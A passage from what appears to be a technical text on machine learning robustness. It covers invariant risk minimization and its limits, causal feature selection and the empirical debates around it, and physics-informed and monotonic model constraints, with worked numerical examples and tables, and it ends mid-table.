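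*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the idea with photographs of cows and camels. Most of the cows stand in green pastures and most of the camels in deserts, so a network can learn to label green landscapes "cow" and will then fail to recognize a cow at the beach. Suppose 80% of the cow pictures from one country show pasture, compared with 90% from another. The link between cows and pasture varies by country, but cows have the same shape in both. Developers usually shuffle all their data together before training, which discards this evidence that pasture is a less reliable cue than shape.

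A numerical example from the same paper shows what to look for. The feature x1 has variance σ², the label y is x1 plus noise of variance σ², and x2 is y plus noise of variance 1. So x1 is a cause of the label and x2 is an effect of it. There are two training environments, one with σ² = 10 and one with σ² = 20. The best weights for predicting y are:

| Features used | Weights when σ² = 10 | Weights when σ² = 20 |
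|---|---|---|
| x1 | 1 | 1 |
| x2 | 0.952 | 0.976 |
| x1 and x2 | 0.091 and 0.909 | 0.048 and 0.952 |

Only the weight for x1 when x1 is the only predictor stays the same across environments. ERM on the pooled data puts nearly all its weight on x2, because x2 predicts y more accurately in both environments. The resulting model would fail badly in a new environment where something other than y determines x2.

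Two obvious remedies do not work here. Under mild conditions, minimizing the loss in the worst environment is equivalent to minimizing a weighted average of the losses across environments, so it also favors x2. Requiring the features to have the same distribution in every environment would exclude x1, because its variance differs between the two environments.

### The IRM objective

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) splits the model into features φ and a classifier w that turns the features into a prediction. Let Rₑ be the average loss in environment e. The objective is

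minimize Σₑ Rₑ(w∘φ) over φ and w, where w must also minimize Rₑ(w∘φ) in each training environment e separately

The sum favors accurate models, and using it without the constraint would be ordinary training on all the environments. The constraint excludes features whose best use differs between environments, such as x2 in the table. The constraint alone would allow features that are zero for every input, since these are equally useless in every environment.

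The problem has two levels, because checking the constraint for any candidate φ means solving another training problem in every environment. That is too slow for a neural network, so Arjovsky and colleagues proposed a practical version, IRMv1:

minimize Σₑ [ Rₑ(φ) + λ·(slope of Rₑ(w·φ) at w = 1)² ] over φ

Here φ is the whole model, and w is a single number that multiplies its output. Fixing w at 1 does not restrict the model, because φ can absorb any rescaling. The slope shows whether making all the outputs slightly larger or smaller would reduce the loss in that environment. If the slope is zero in every environment, 1 is the best multiplier in all of them. In the example, a model that predicts 0.96·x2 has a nonzero penalty, because a smaller multiplier would reduce the loss in the first environment and a larger one would reduce it in the second. The developer chooses λ, the weight of the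 penalty, and λ = 0 gives ERM.

### Colored MNIST

Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRMv1 on a modified set of handwritten digits. The label was 0 for digits 0 to 4 and 1 for digits 5 to 9, but they flipped it at random for a quarter of the images. A model that uses only the digit's shape can therefore be right at most 75% of the time. They then colored each image red or green. The color matched the label for 80% of the images in one training environment, 90% in the other and only 10% in the test environment.

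| Model | Accuracy in training environments | Accuracy in test environment |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRMv1 | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on images without color | 73.5% | 73.0% |

IRMv1 came fairly close to the performance of a model without color input, although nobody had specified that color was the problem. Color predicts the training labels better than shape does, so this is a structural failure rather than underspecification, and IRMv1 had to have lower training accuracy as a result.

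The choice of settings also helped IRMv1. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, point out that Arjovsky and colleagues used results from the test environment to select the IRMv1 network. Kamath and colleagues repeated the experiment with random settings and squared loss. IRMv1 still had a much lower test loss than ERM. But when they selected the network with the best training objective, which is all a developer could do in practice, its test loss was higher than that of a model that always outputs zero.

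### Gaps that every environment shares

In the two-feature example from the beginning, x2 equals x1 and y is x1 plus noise. If this is true in every environment, every pair of weights with w1 + w2 = 1 minimizes the loss in all of them, so every such pair satisfies the IRM constraint and IRM removes none of the ambiguity.

If we add one environment where x2 = −x1, its loss is lowest when w1 − w2 = 1, so (1, 0) is the only model that is best in every environment. It is then also the only minimum of the pooled loss, so ERM would find it without any penalty. In this example, IRM has no advantage over ERM, whether or not the environments determine a single best model.

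The limitation is general because the IRM objective uses only the model's outputs on data from the training environments. Two models with the same outputs on that data get the same score, however much they differ elsewhere. IRM can improve on ERM when a spurious feature carries extra information about the label and the strength of that link varies between the training environments, as with color in Colored MNIST, but it cannot make up for data that all of the environments lack.

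*Against All Likelihood* (2026) calls IRM "doubly underspecified" because developers observe only some of the environments and only finitely many examples from each. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, notes that a spurious feature can look invariant when the environments do not vary the right factors. Environments that differ only slightly are not much better than identical ones. A theorem in *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) shows that if the training environments are very similar and a model achieves low loss using spurious features, its IRMv1 penalty can be small in training but large in the test environments.

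### More spurious features than environments

Even environments that vary the right factors may be too few. In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) analyzed data with invariant features, which have the same relation to the label everywhere, and spurious features, whose averages for each label depend on the environment. Assuming unlimited data and a linear φ, they found that the best solution to the IRM problem ignores the spurious features if there are more environments than spurious dimensions, and uses them otherwise.

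Suppose a model predicts a disease, and its inputs include two spurious features, each with independent noise of variance 1. In hospital A, the features average 1 and 3 for patients with the disease, and −1 and −3 for patients without it. In hospital B, they average 3 and 1 for patients with the disease, and −3 and −1 for patients without it. Each feature's link to the disease differs between the hospitals, but in both hospitals the sum of the two features averages 4 for patients with the disease and −4 for patients without it, with the same spread. The best weight for the sum is therefore the same in both hospitals, so the sum satisfies the IRM constraint. Including it reduces the training loss, so the best IRM solution includes it.

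In a third hospital, where the features average 1 and −3 for patients with the disease, their sum averages −2, which has the wrong sign. If the training data had included this hospital, no informative combination of the spurious features would have satisfied the constraint. Three environments are enough for two spurious features, but an image may have thousands of spurious dimensions, and few developers have that many environments.

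Rosenfeld and colleagues proved that a model using only spurious features can satisfy the constraint and make fewer training errors than the best invariant model when there are too few environments and the spurious signal is strong enough. In the example, a model using the sum alone would misclassify about 0.2% of patients in hospitals A and B.

For the nonlinear case, they constructed a model that ignores the spurious features on nearly all the training data and behaves like the ERM solution elsewhere. Its penalty shrinks exponentially as the number of spurious dimensions grows, so its objective value is almost the same as the intended model's. In a sufficiently different environment where the spurious links are reversed, it gets almost every answer wrong. The model resembles the network in the previous section that was invariant only within the augmented range. The nonlinear theorem proves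 only that such a model exists, and training may not find it. The linear theorem is about the best solution itself.

### A penalty that allows a spurious feature

Kamath and colleagues found a problem that adding environments may not fix. IRMv1 replaces the classifier w with a single multiplier, which weakens the constraint. To show this, they reduced Colored MNIST to two bits, x1 for the digit and x2 for the color. Both bits and the label y are either +1 or −1. x1 equals y 90% of the time in every environment, while x2 differs from y with probability β, which is 0.2 in one training environment and 0.25 in the other. The digit therefore predicts the label better than the color does, unlike in the original Colored MNIST.

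Let a be the model's output when both bits are +1, and b its output when x1 is +1 and x2 is −1. Reversing both bits reverses the sign of the output. With squared loss, 1 is the best multiplier when the average of f² equals the average of f·y, which gives

(0.9 − 0.8β)·a² + (0.1 + 0.8β)·b² = (0.9 − β)·a + (β − 0.1)·b

Both sides of the equation change linearly with β, so a model that satisfies it in two environments satisfies it for every β. Four models do this, and the table compares them with ERM, using half the squared error as the loss.

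| Model | a | b | Loss at β = 0.2 | Loss at β = 0.25 | Loss at β = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always zero | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Digit only | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Digit and color, mostly digit | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Digit and opposite color, mostly digit | 0.29 | 0.96 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.12 |
| ERM | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |

With a very large λ, IRMv1 selects whichever of the first four has the lowest training loss, which is the model with a = 0.96 and b = 0.29. Changing the color shifts this model's output by 0.66, compared with 0.49 for ERM. The penalty has therefore made the model rely more on color, and its loss is higher than ERM's when the color is usually wrong.

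The selected model is not truly invariant. In both training environments, its output is slightly too high when digit and color agree and too low when they disagree, and no single multiplier can correct both errors. The original IRM allows w to be any function, so w could adjust the two outputs separately. The best adjustments would differ between environments, so the original constraint excludes this model and leaves the digit-only model as the best choice. Adding any number of training environments with β below 0.28 would not change which model IRMv1 selects.

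The practical harm in this example is limited. The outputs of ERM, the digit-only model and the IRMv1 model all have the same sign as x1, so each model is correct 90% of the time and they differ only in confidence. When Kamath and colleagues trained real networks on the corresponding colored digits, IRMv1 did about as well as ERM rather than worse. The failure was clearer in a network that processed shape and color separately.

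Kamath and colleagues also showed that an exact constraint is fragile. For three environments in which the digit predicts the wrong label 25% of the time and the color does so 10%, 20% or 30% of the time, the multiplier constraint leads to the right model. After they shifted these rates by at most half a percentage point, as random sampling might, the only model that satisfied the constraint was the one that always outputs zero. A moderate λ tolerates such differences, but they knew of no principled way to choose it.

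### Shortcuts in text

IRMv1 can nevertheless work well when the environments expose a particular shortcut. In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) tested it on three kinds of shortcut in text. For the first, they inserted words that matched the label 70% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other. For the second, a hidden variable influenced both the label and the inserted words, which reflected that variable with 99% reliability in one environment and 90% in the other. For the third, they selected texts so that a particular feature agreed with the label in 70% or 90% of them.

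They applied all three to Amazon book reviews (helpful or unhelpful), news articles (four topics) and film plots (thriller or romance). The off-distribution test reversed the shortcut completely.

| Shortcut | Dataset | In-distribution accuracy, ERM / IRMv1 | Accuracy with shortcut reversed, ERM / IRMv1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Produced by the label | Book reviews | 81.4% / 75.8% | 11.7% / 67.2% |
| Produced by the label | News | 81.0% / 76.9% | 41.7% / 79.8% |
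| Produced by the label | Film plots | 81.2% / 79.0% | 14.7% / 72.8% |
| Hidden common cause | Book reviews | 86.9% / 83.3% | 50.1% / 63.8% |
| Hidden common cause | News | 86.2% / 74.5% | 24.4% / 69.9% |
| Hidden common cause | Film plots | 74.0% / 71.8% | 62.2% / 69.1% |
| Selection of texts | Book reviews | 84.3% / 78.8% | 54.4% / 72.1% |
| Selection of texts | News | 92.6% / 88.1% | 75.6% / 83.6% |
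| Selection of texts | Film plots | 79.4% / 71.6% | 20.9% / 70.1% |

When the shortcut was reversed, IRMv1 was more accurate than ERM in all nine cases, by 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points. On in-distribution data, it was less accurate in all nine, by 2.2 to 11.7 points. Some loss is unavoidable there, because the shortcuts did help to predict the labels. The reversed test is also the most favorable to IRMv1, and ERM will be more accurate if a shortcut still works in deployment.

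Grunenwald and colleagues then varied the difference in the shortcut's strength between the two training environments. With no difference, IRMv1 did no better than ERM, as expected from the two-feature example. A small difference was often enough for IRMv1 to help, and it tended to help more as the difference grew.

They also tested shortcuts closer to those in real data. In a collection of biographies, they paired professions with different gender balances, such as physician and nurse. Gender matched the typical gender of the profession for 99% of the people in one training environment, 80% in the other and none in the test environment. Over ten pairs, IRMv1 raised average test accuracy from 43% to 79%. The gains were larger for professions with similar biographies, where the text offers fewer cues other than gender. For attorneys and paralegals, accuracy rose from 8% to 47%, but this was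 still slightly worse than guessing.

Another experiment shows that a stronger penalty can reduce average accuracy. The team inserted the names of two actors into film reviews, so that Morgan Freeman usually appeared in positive ones and Adam Sandler in negative ones. When the names were misleading, ERM was right 57% of the time and IRMv1 with λ = 100 was right 67% of the time. But on reviews without inserted names, accuracy fell from 76% to 72%. The average over all test conditions was 70% for IRMv1 with λ = 100, 74% for ERM and slightly above 74% for IRMv1 with λ = 10.

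The setup of these experiments favored IRM in several ways. The team constructed the environments so that the strength of a known shortcut varied. With two environments and one designed shortcut, the environments probably outnumbered the important spurious dimensions, as Rosenfeld and colleagues' linear theorem requires. The team also trained only a linear layer on top of a frozen language model. Grunenwald and colleagues warn that a larger trainable network might satisfy the penalty without generalizing as intended. They also cite earlier work on logical relations between sentences, where IRM helped little when the environments were natural genres of text and did better when researchers constructed them around a known bias.

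### How many environments are enough

Arjovsky and colleagues' theorem for linear models requires about d − r + d/r sufficiently different environments, where d is the number of input dimensions and r is the number of independent features that φ keeps. With 10 invariant and 90 spurious dimensions, this comes to 100 environments if φ keeps exactly the invariant ones. Rosenfeld and colleagues' condition requires 91. Colored MNIST and the text experiments, where only one shortcut varied, each used only two environments.

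More recent theory gives more weight to how much the environments differ. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, measure this diversity by a number γ. For one type of shift, they find that the number of examples needed from each environment is proportional to

k(d − k) / (E·γ²)

where k is the number of invariant dimensions and E the number of environments. Twice as many environments halve the examples needed from each, while doubling γ reduces them to a quarter. If γ is close to zero, no realistic amount of data is enough. Zheng (2026), in *How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?*, likewise calculates that the examples needed per environment fall as environments are added, but only down to a fixed minimum.

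Even when data contain enough information to identify an invariant relation, there may be no practical way to find it. *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* (2025) describes conditions under which unlimited data from finitely many environments identify the variables in a linear invariant relation. But Zhou and colleagues show that, if a related problem is as hard as they assume, there are cases where an exhaustive search would find a single invariant dimension from a reasonable amount of data but no efficient algorithm could.

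Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025), in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, make weaker assumptions. They suppose that the training environments are a random sample from a larger population of environments and that at least one model in the class does reasonably well in all of them. Instead of using IRM, they select the model whose worst error across the training environments is lowest. ERM can fail at this task because it would select a model with no errors in half the environments and 50% error in the other half over a model with 30% error everywhere.

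The number of environments needed depends on what Dwork and colleagues call the domain shattering dimension. This is the size of the largest set of environments such that, for every way of splitting the set into two groups, some model in the class does well on the first group and badly on the second. If the dimension is D and the developer has n environments, the selected model does badly in at most about D/n of new environments, ignoring logarithmic factors. Dwork and colleagues also prove a nearly matching lower bound, so no other method could do much better in general.

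This guarantee covers a random new environment from the same population and allows failure in a small share of such environments. If a spurious link is reversed in one hospital in a thousand, a model could fail there and still meet a guarantee for 99% of hospitals. A developer worried about that reversal has to find such a hospital and include it in the training environments.

Splitting an existing dataset is not a reliable substitute for collecting data from new environments. Arjovsky and colleagues note that two random halves of a dataset have the same distribution, so comparing them cannot show which relations are invariant. Splitting by an arbitrary variable can produce groups that really differ, but it may also introduce spurious links or destroy the invariant relation.

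## Predicting from causal features

Instead of searching several environments for stable links, as IRM does, developers who know what causes the label may be able to say in advance which links will be stable. Their argument has three premises:

1. A mechanism produces the label from its direct causes and some random noise.
2. The new environment may change anything else, but it leaves this mechanism and the noise alone.
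3. The model's inputs include all the direct causes, and no unmeasured factor influences both them and the label.

It follows that P(y | causes) is the same in every environment. A model that has learned this relation will still be right in a new environment, as long as the training data covered the values the causes take there.

Under these premises, the causal model has the lowest worst-case error over arbitrarily large changes to the features. But a model that also uses other features may be more accurate in an environment that has changed only a little.

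### Finding causes by testing for invariance

*Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) uses invariance to identify causes. If the direct causes have an invariant relation with the label, then a set of features without one can't be the full set of direct causes. The paper's method, invariant causal prediction, tests every subset of the features for invariance and returns only the features common to all the subsets that pass.

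Suppose x1 has variance 1, y is x1 plus noise of variance 1, and x2 is y plus noise of variance 1. In a second environment, x1 has variance 4 and nothing else changes. The table gives the best weights for predicting y and the variance of the remaining error.

| Features | First environment | Second environment | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | error 2 | error 5 | No |
| x1 | weight 1, error 1 | weight 1, error 1 | Yes |
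| x2 | weight 0.67, error 0.67 | weight 0.83, error 0.83 | No |
| x1 and x2 | weights 0.5 and 0.5, error 0.5 | weights 0.5 and 0.5, error 0.5 | Yes |

Only x1 is in both of the subsets that pass, so the method returns x1, which is the cause. If each test wrongly rejects an invariant subset at most 5% of the time, the true set of causes passes with at least 95% probability. When it passes, the method can return only true causes, which proves the guarantee.

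The method may also return no features. With a single environment, every subset passes, including the empty one, so no feature is common to them all. Peters and colleagues show that the guarantee still holds when developers split one dataset into environments, provided they do so by something the label does not influence, such as a variable recorded earlier. The method requires the label's noise to have the same distribution in every environment. In the numerical example that introduced IRM, the noise varied between environments, so with enough data every subset would fail. Testing every subset is also slow, since 25 features have about 33 million subsets.

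The table also shows that the causes may not be the best features for prediction. In both environments, adding x2 to x1 halves the error. But if x2 became −y plus noise in a new environment where x1 again had variance 1, the error of the model using both features would rise to 3.5, while the error of the model using only x1 would stay at 1.

### Where the premises fail

Developers rarely measure every cause. Suppose y = x1 + x3 and nobody records x3. The average y for a given x1 then depends on how x1 and x3 vary together, which may differ between hospitals even if the mechanism is the same.

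Mechanisms also change between domains. In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, Nastl and Hardt cite research in which smaller classes improved results in Tennessee but did much less in California. They also describe a study of pneumonia patients in which those with asthma were less likely to die, because hospitals admitted them to intensive care. A model trained on these records could wrongly recommend treating asthmatic patients at home.

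In many tasks the label causes the features. For example, a disease produces its symptoms, which are often the best evidence for it, but a model restricted to the label's causes cannot use them.

### Sixteen tests on real data

In 2024, Nastl and Hardt tested whether causal features help in practice on 16 classification tasks with tabular data on health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Each task had a natural split between training and new environments. To predict income, for example, they trained models on eight regions of the United States and tested them on New England.

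The researchers classified the features using published research, government sources and advice from a medical practitioner. They counted a feature as causal if it almost certainly affected the label and it was hard to argue that the label affected the feature. A wider "arguably causal" set added features that plausibly affected the label, though this was uncertain, and features where the influence ran both ways. Of the 25 features for diabetes, four were causal: sex, education, marital status and past smoking. The wider set had 17, including obesity and diet, which affect the risk of diabetes but may also change after a diagnosis. Six others, such as high blood pressure and past strokes, were anti-causal, meaning that diabetes contributes to them.

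For each set of features, they tried up to 23 learning methods with 50 settings each, and selected models by in-distribution accuracy. They trained 42,000 models for the main results. In all 16 tasks, using every feature gave the best accuracy both in-distribution and out-of-distribution, within the margin of error. In every task except hospital mortality, accuracy in the new environment fell no more with all features than with causal features, and in seven tasks it fell significantly less. In the hospital mortality task, the causal model avoided a drop by predicting the most common outcome for everyone.

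Adding anti-causal features to the causal ones improved off-distribution accuracy in all five tasks that had them. By themselves, the anti-causal features were no better in-distribution than always predicting the most common label, and in two of the five tasks they did extremely badly off-distribution. IRM and related methods, which the team could run on eight tasks, never improved on ordinary training with the arguably causal features. Invariant causal prediction found causes in only one of six tasks.

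The narrow causal set performed poorly partly because it carried little information. In seven tasks, models using it did little more than predict the majority label. For hospital mortality, it contained only age, sex, ethnicity, height and weight, out of 7,491 features. The arguably causal set is a fairer test, but it still gave no advantage. In 15 tasks, the drop in accuracy between environments was indistinguishable between models using this set and models using all features.

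Nastl and Hardt trained another 468,000 models, mostly to check whether misclassified features could explain the result. They removed causal features one at a time, added single features to the wider set, and tried 500 random subsets in each of 14 tasks. Only one task, predicting whether a student answers a question correctly, had subsets that clearly beat the full set off-distribution. All of those subsets lacked the feature that names the skill (such as rounding) being tested. That feature is one of the clearest causes in the study, so the exception does not support selecting causal features.

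They also simulated data in which they could control the size of the change. Predicting from causal features worked better only when the change was large and affected the anti-causal features alone.

### The reply that the causal features were not stable

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, argue that these results do not contradict causal theory. For three tasks with the largest gaps between causal and all-feature models (income, public health insurance and voting), they examined Nastl and Hardt's measurements of how much each feature's link with the label changed between environments. Many of the features with the largest changes had been classed as causal or arguably causal, such as place of birth and race in the income task. Many non-causal features hardly changed, so a model using all features could rely on them.

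Machlanski and colleagues infer that either the classification was wrong or there were unmeasured confounders, factors that influence both a feature and the label. The measurements cannot fully settle this because each covers only one feature. In the example y = x1 + x3, the link between x1 and y can change even though the relation of y to both causes together is stable.

Their synthetic example shows when the ranking would reverse. The label is

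y = a·x + s·(b·r) + noise

where x is the causal feature and r stands for the non-causal ones. In training s = 1. If s stays at 1 in the test data, the model with all features wins, and if s becomes −1, the causal model wins. To see the size of the effect, take a single r with b = 1, let r and the noise each have variance 1, and let x, r and the noise be independent. The model with all features then has an error of 1 when s = 1 and 5 when s = −1, while the causal model has an error of 2 in both cases.

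The example is less clearly about causality than its labels suggest. If the equation describes how y arises, then r is also a cause, and its effect on y has changed sign. The example shows the benefit of leaving out an unstable feature, whether or not it is causal.

*Can predictive models be used for causal inference?* (Pichler and Hartig, 2023) simulates predicting lung cancer from smoking, diet and lung volume, where lung volume does not cause the cancer. Models with all three features were more accurate on data like the training data. Models with only smoking and diet were more accurate in a simulated clinical trial, where the selection of participants had removed the correlations found in the training data. *CAFE* (2026) uses an estimated causal structure to construct new features for tables. Under artificial changes that preserved the causal mechanisms, its performance fell about a quarter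 to a third as much as that of the best correlation-based systems. When the data came from a different state or a later year, with no assurance that the mechanisms were the same, it kept 91% to 95% of its in-distribution performance.

Nastl and Hardt accept the theory but doubt that its assumptions hold in common tabular data, and the reply largely confirms that they did not. Machlanski and colleagues also criticize the original study for not checking whether features were stable before including them. A developer could check this across several training environments, but usually has no labels from the environment where the model will be used.

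### Hidden confounding as an explanation

In *When Shift Happens*, Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) attribute the success of models that use all features to hidden confounders whose distribution changes between environments. For example, a state's economic policy may affect both household income and who receives food stamps.

Suppose that y = x1 + u, where nobody measures u, and that u averages 0 in the training data and 2 in a new state. The predictions of a model that uses only x1 will be 2 too low on average there. Now add a feature x2 that closely tracks u in every state. If u varied enough in training for the model to learn the right weight for x2, the model will correct most of this error, even though x2 does not cause y. Features that stand in for a hidden cause are called proxies.

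The paper's theory uses mutual information, I(A; B), which measures how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. Let φ be the features that the model extracts, ŷ its prediction and E the environment. Then

I(y; ŷ) = I(φ; y | E) − I(φ; y | ŷ) + ½[I(y; E) − I(y; E | φ)] + ½[I(φ; E) − I(φ; E | y)]

The first term is the information that the features contain about the label within an environment. The second is the information about the label that the features contain but the prediction lacks. The brackets depend on how labels and features differ between environments, and I(y; E | φ) would be zero if the features had an invariant relation with the label. Reddy and colleagues argue that both brackets vanish under hidden confounding if the features are all causes of the label or all effects of it. They conclude that models should learn relations specific to each environment instead of a single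 invariant one.

This simplification does not hold in general. For example, an unmeasured policy might set x = 0 and y = 0 for nearly everyone in one state, and x = 1 and y = 1 for nearly everyone in another state of equal size. In the pooled data, x predicts y almost perfectly, so the predictive information is close to its maximum of 1 bit. But within each state, x gives almost no information about y, so the shortened formula gives a value near zero. The full formula gives the right answer, with each bracket close to 1. Even the full formula describes only the environments that E covers and does not guarantee accuracy in a new one.

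The experiments used tasks from the same benchmark as most of Nastl and Hardt's. The table shows average accuracy over several tasks, with random settings for each method.

| Method | In-distribution, all features | Off-distribution, causal | Off-distribution, arguably causal | Off-distribution, all features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (decision trees) | 85.2% | 69.9% | 76.7% | 77.0% |
| Ordinary neural network | 83.6% | 69.7% | 73.8% | 73.3% |
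| Group DRO (minimizes the worst group's loss) | 78.4% | 69.6% | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| IRM | 71.2% | 61.2% | 63.0% | 64.9% |
| VREX (penalizes differences in loss between environments) | 59.7% | 56.6% | 63.5% | 63.1% |

The narrow causal set does worst for every method. For three of the five methods, the arguably causal features do slightly better off-distribution than all features, so using all features is not always best. But the best overall result comes from ordinary training on all features. In the slides for the 2026 conference version of *When Shifts Happen*, Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues again report a large gap between an ordinary network (80.9% off-distribution) and IRM (65.5%).

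The evidence that hidden confounding caused these results is indirect. Reddy and colleagues found that the features, the labels and the relations between them all changed across environments, but a change in the mechanism could produce the same pattern. Their measurements are also doubtful, because they put I(y; E | x) at about 2 for seven of eight tasks, and mutual information with a yes-or-no label cannot exceed 1 bit. Proxies could still plausibly explain why extra features help, but the experiments do not show how much of the benefit comes from proxies.

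### What a causal diagram can require

A causal diagram has an arrow from each cause to its effects. To serve as a requirement, it also needs marks on the parts that may change. Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, give an example with two causes of skin cancer and two symptoms. A model has to work for a new group of patients with different skin tones, which alters the first symptom. The features it may use depend on what else changes:

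| What changes in the new group | Features with an invariant relation to the cancer |
|---|---|
| Only how common the causes are | Both causes and both symptoms |
| How the first symptom arises | Both causes and the second symptom |
| How both symptoms arise | Both causes |
| How the causes produce cancer | No set that the diagram can guarantee |

Using only the causes is therefore the cautious choice, but it discards useful evidence if a symptom is stable. When developers don't know whether the second symptom is stable, a few labeled examples from the new group may be enough to find out. Kostin and colleagues prove for linear regression that the number of examples needed to choose reliably between two candidate models is roughly proportional to 1/Δ, where Δ is the difference between the models' errors in the new group. Δ is usually large when the environments differ greatly, so causal knowledge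 is most useful in that case.

The causal diagram must be known or estimated before it can guide feature selection. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly of Markov Boundary*, Wan, Gorantla and colleagues (2026) studied the smallest set of features that contains all the available information about the label, assuming that the diagram stays the same. This set consists of the label's causes, its effects and the other causes of those effects. In 3,450 simulated tasks, training on the true set reduced a neural network's error by a median of 24%, but sets estimated from the data by algorithms rarely did better than using all features. Leaving out a feature that belonged in the set also did more harm than including one that did not, which is a further reason to be wary of selecting causal features very conservatively.

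For the skin-cancer model, a requirement could read:

The model may use both causes and the second symptom. Its relation to the diagnosis must hold across skin tones and across groups in which the causes are more or less common. This claim does not cover changes in how the causes produce cancer, in how the second symptom arises, or in unmeasured factors that affect the diagnosis.

The same approach would have helped with the pneumonia records. A diagram that included treatment would have shown that asthma patients' low death rate depended on intensive care, so the same rate could not be assumed for patients treated at home.

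## Physical laws, monotonicity and other domain constraints

A causal diagram limits which features a model may use, while other domain knowledge limits its predictions. For example, water that enters a pipe has to leave it, and a later tumor stage should never raise a patient's predicted survival. Developers can penalize violations of such rules during training or build a model whose predictions cannot violate them.

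### Penalizing violations

Raissi, Perdikaris and Karniadakis (2017), in *Physics Informed Deep Learning (Part I)*, introduced the best-known version of the penalty, the physics-informed neural network. The network u(t, x) predicts a physical quantity, such as the velocity of a fluid, at time t and position x. The quantity obeys a differential equation, which relates its rates of change. Moving every term of the equation to one side gives a residual f(t, x), which is zero everywhere for the true solution. Training minimizes

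(1/N) Σ (u(tᵢ, xᵢ) − uᵢ)² + λ·(1/M) Σ f(tⱼ, xⱼ)²

The first sum is the error on N known values. The second is the squared residual at M further points, called collocation points, which don't need known values. Raissi and colleagues added the two sums with equal weight (λ = 1), while later researchers often adjust λ.

One of their examples was Burgers' equation, a simple model of fluid flow:

∂u/∂t + u·∂u/∂x − (0.01/π)·∂²u/∂x² = 0

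They gave the network 100 known values, all from the starting state or the edges of the region, and 10,000 collocation points. Its predictions for the whole region differed from the exact solution by 0.07%. The 100 values alone would have left the interior undetermined. The equation has only one solution for a given starting state and edge values, so adding it in principle removes all the underspecification.

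### Building the law into the model

Suppose water flows into a junction at 10 kg per second and leaves through two pipes. A network predicts outflows of 6.4 and 4.2, which add up to 10.6. A final layer can subtract half of the excess from each prediction, giving 6.1 and 3.9. Alternatively, the network can predict only the first outflow, and the layer can calculate the other as 10 − 6.4 = 3.6. Either way, the flows balance for every input, including inputs unlike the training data.

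The two corrections differ in accuracy. If the true outflows are 6.0 and 4.0, the squared errors add up to 0.20 before any correction, 0.02 after sharing the excess and 0.32 after calculating one flow from the other. If the true flows balance, sharing the excess equally can never increase this sum, but calculating one flow from the other can, because the error in the first flow carries over to the second.

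A penalty reduces the imbalance but does not remove it. Suppose that 6.4 and 4.2 are training labels from imprecise flow meters, and the developer adds λ(y1 + y2 − 10)² to the squared error. The predictions that minimize this loss are still out of balance by 0.6/(1 + 2λ), which is 0.2 for λ = 1 and about 0.03 for λ = 10.

Beucler, Pritchard and colleagues (2019), in *Enforcing Analytic Constraints in Neural-Networks Emulating Physical Systems*, compared both approaches on a much larger problem. Their networks predict how heat and water move within a column of air due to clouds and storms too small for a climate model to resolve. The predictions should conserve energy, water and two kinds of radiation. In the version that enforces these laws exactly, the network predicts all but four of the outputs, and a fixed layer calculates those four from the conservation laws. The training loss includes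 the calculated outputs, so the network learns to account for this calculation.

The exact version conserved all four quantities to within rounding error, and its average error was within 3% of the best unconstrained network's. As in the junction example, the calculated outputs had larger errors, which the team could reduce by giving them more weight in the loss. With a penalty, by contrast, predictions became less accurate as conservation improved. Enforcing the laws made the total in the energy equation more accurate, but not each of its parts.

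Another way to guarantee that the output obeys a law is to have the network predict an underlying quantity and derive the output from it. *Linearly Constrained Neural Networks* (2020) uses this approach for constraints on vector fields and reports better performance than with a penalty. As with rotation-equivariant layers, the guarantee holds for every input.

An exact constraint causes errors if the law it enforces leaves something out. If the junction leaks, the true outflows add up to less than 10, but the final layer still forces the predicted outflows to add up to 10.

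### Monotonic models

A model is monotonic in a feature if raising that feature, with all others fixed, never lowers the output (or never raises it). A linear model is increasing in x1 if w1 is not negative. A neural network is increasing in x1 if no weight on any path from x1 to the output is negative and the functions between layers never decrease. For example, in

f(x1, x2) = 2·max(0, x1 − 1) + 3·max(0, x1 − 4·x2)

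raising x1 cannot lower either term. The weight on x2 is free to be negative, because nothing has been required of x2. To keep a weight positive, the developer can write it as eᵛ and let training adjust v. For a decreasing relation, the developer feeds in −x1 instead of x1.

If every function between layers is max(0, ·), as in many networks, this design also prevents the slope in x1 from decreasing as x1 rises, so the model cannot represent a risk that climbs and then levels off. Functions that level off themselves, such as the S-shaped logistic function, avoid this problem.

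A feature with only a few levels allows a simpler design. A survival model might start from a score of 2.0 for stage 1, subtract 0.5 for stage 2 and subtract another 1.2 for stage 3. The logistic function turns these scores into survival probabilities of 88%, 82% and 57%. Training sets the amounts subtracted but cannot make them negative.

The guarantee applies only when stage changes and all other inputs stay the same. If a hospital's late-stage patients are much younger than its other patients, their average predicted survival may still be higher.

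Nor does monotonicity always improve accuracy, as the prostate-cancer study showed.

### Why a penalty can fail when the law is true

Krishnapriyan, Gholami and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing possible failure modes in physics-informed neural networks*, tested the physics-informed loss on some very simple equations. One of them, ∂u/∂t + β·∂u/∂x = 0, describes a pattern that moves at speed β without changing shape. A pattern that starts as sin(x) is sin(x − βt) at time t. The networks nevertheless failed at higher speeds:

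| Speed β | Error with ordinary training | Error with gradual training |
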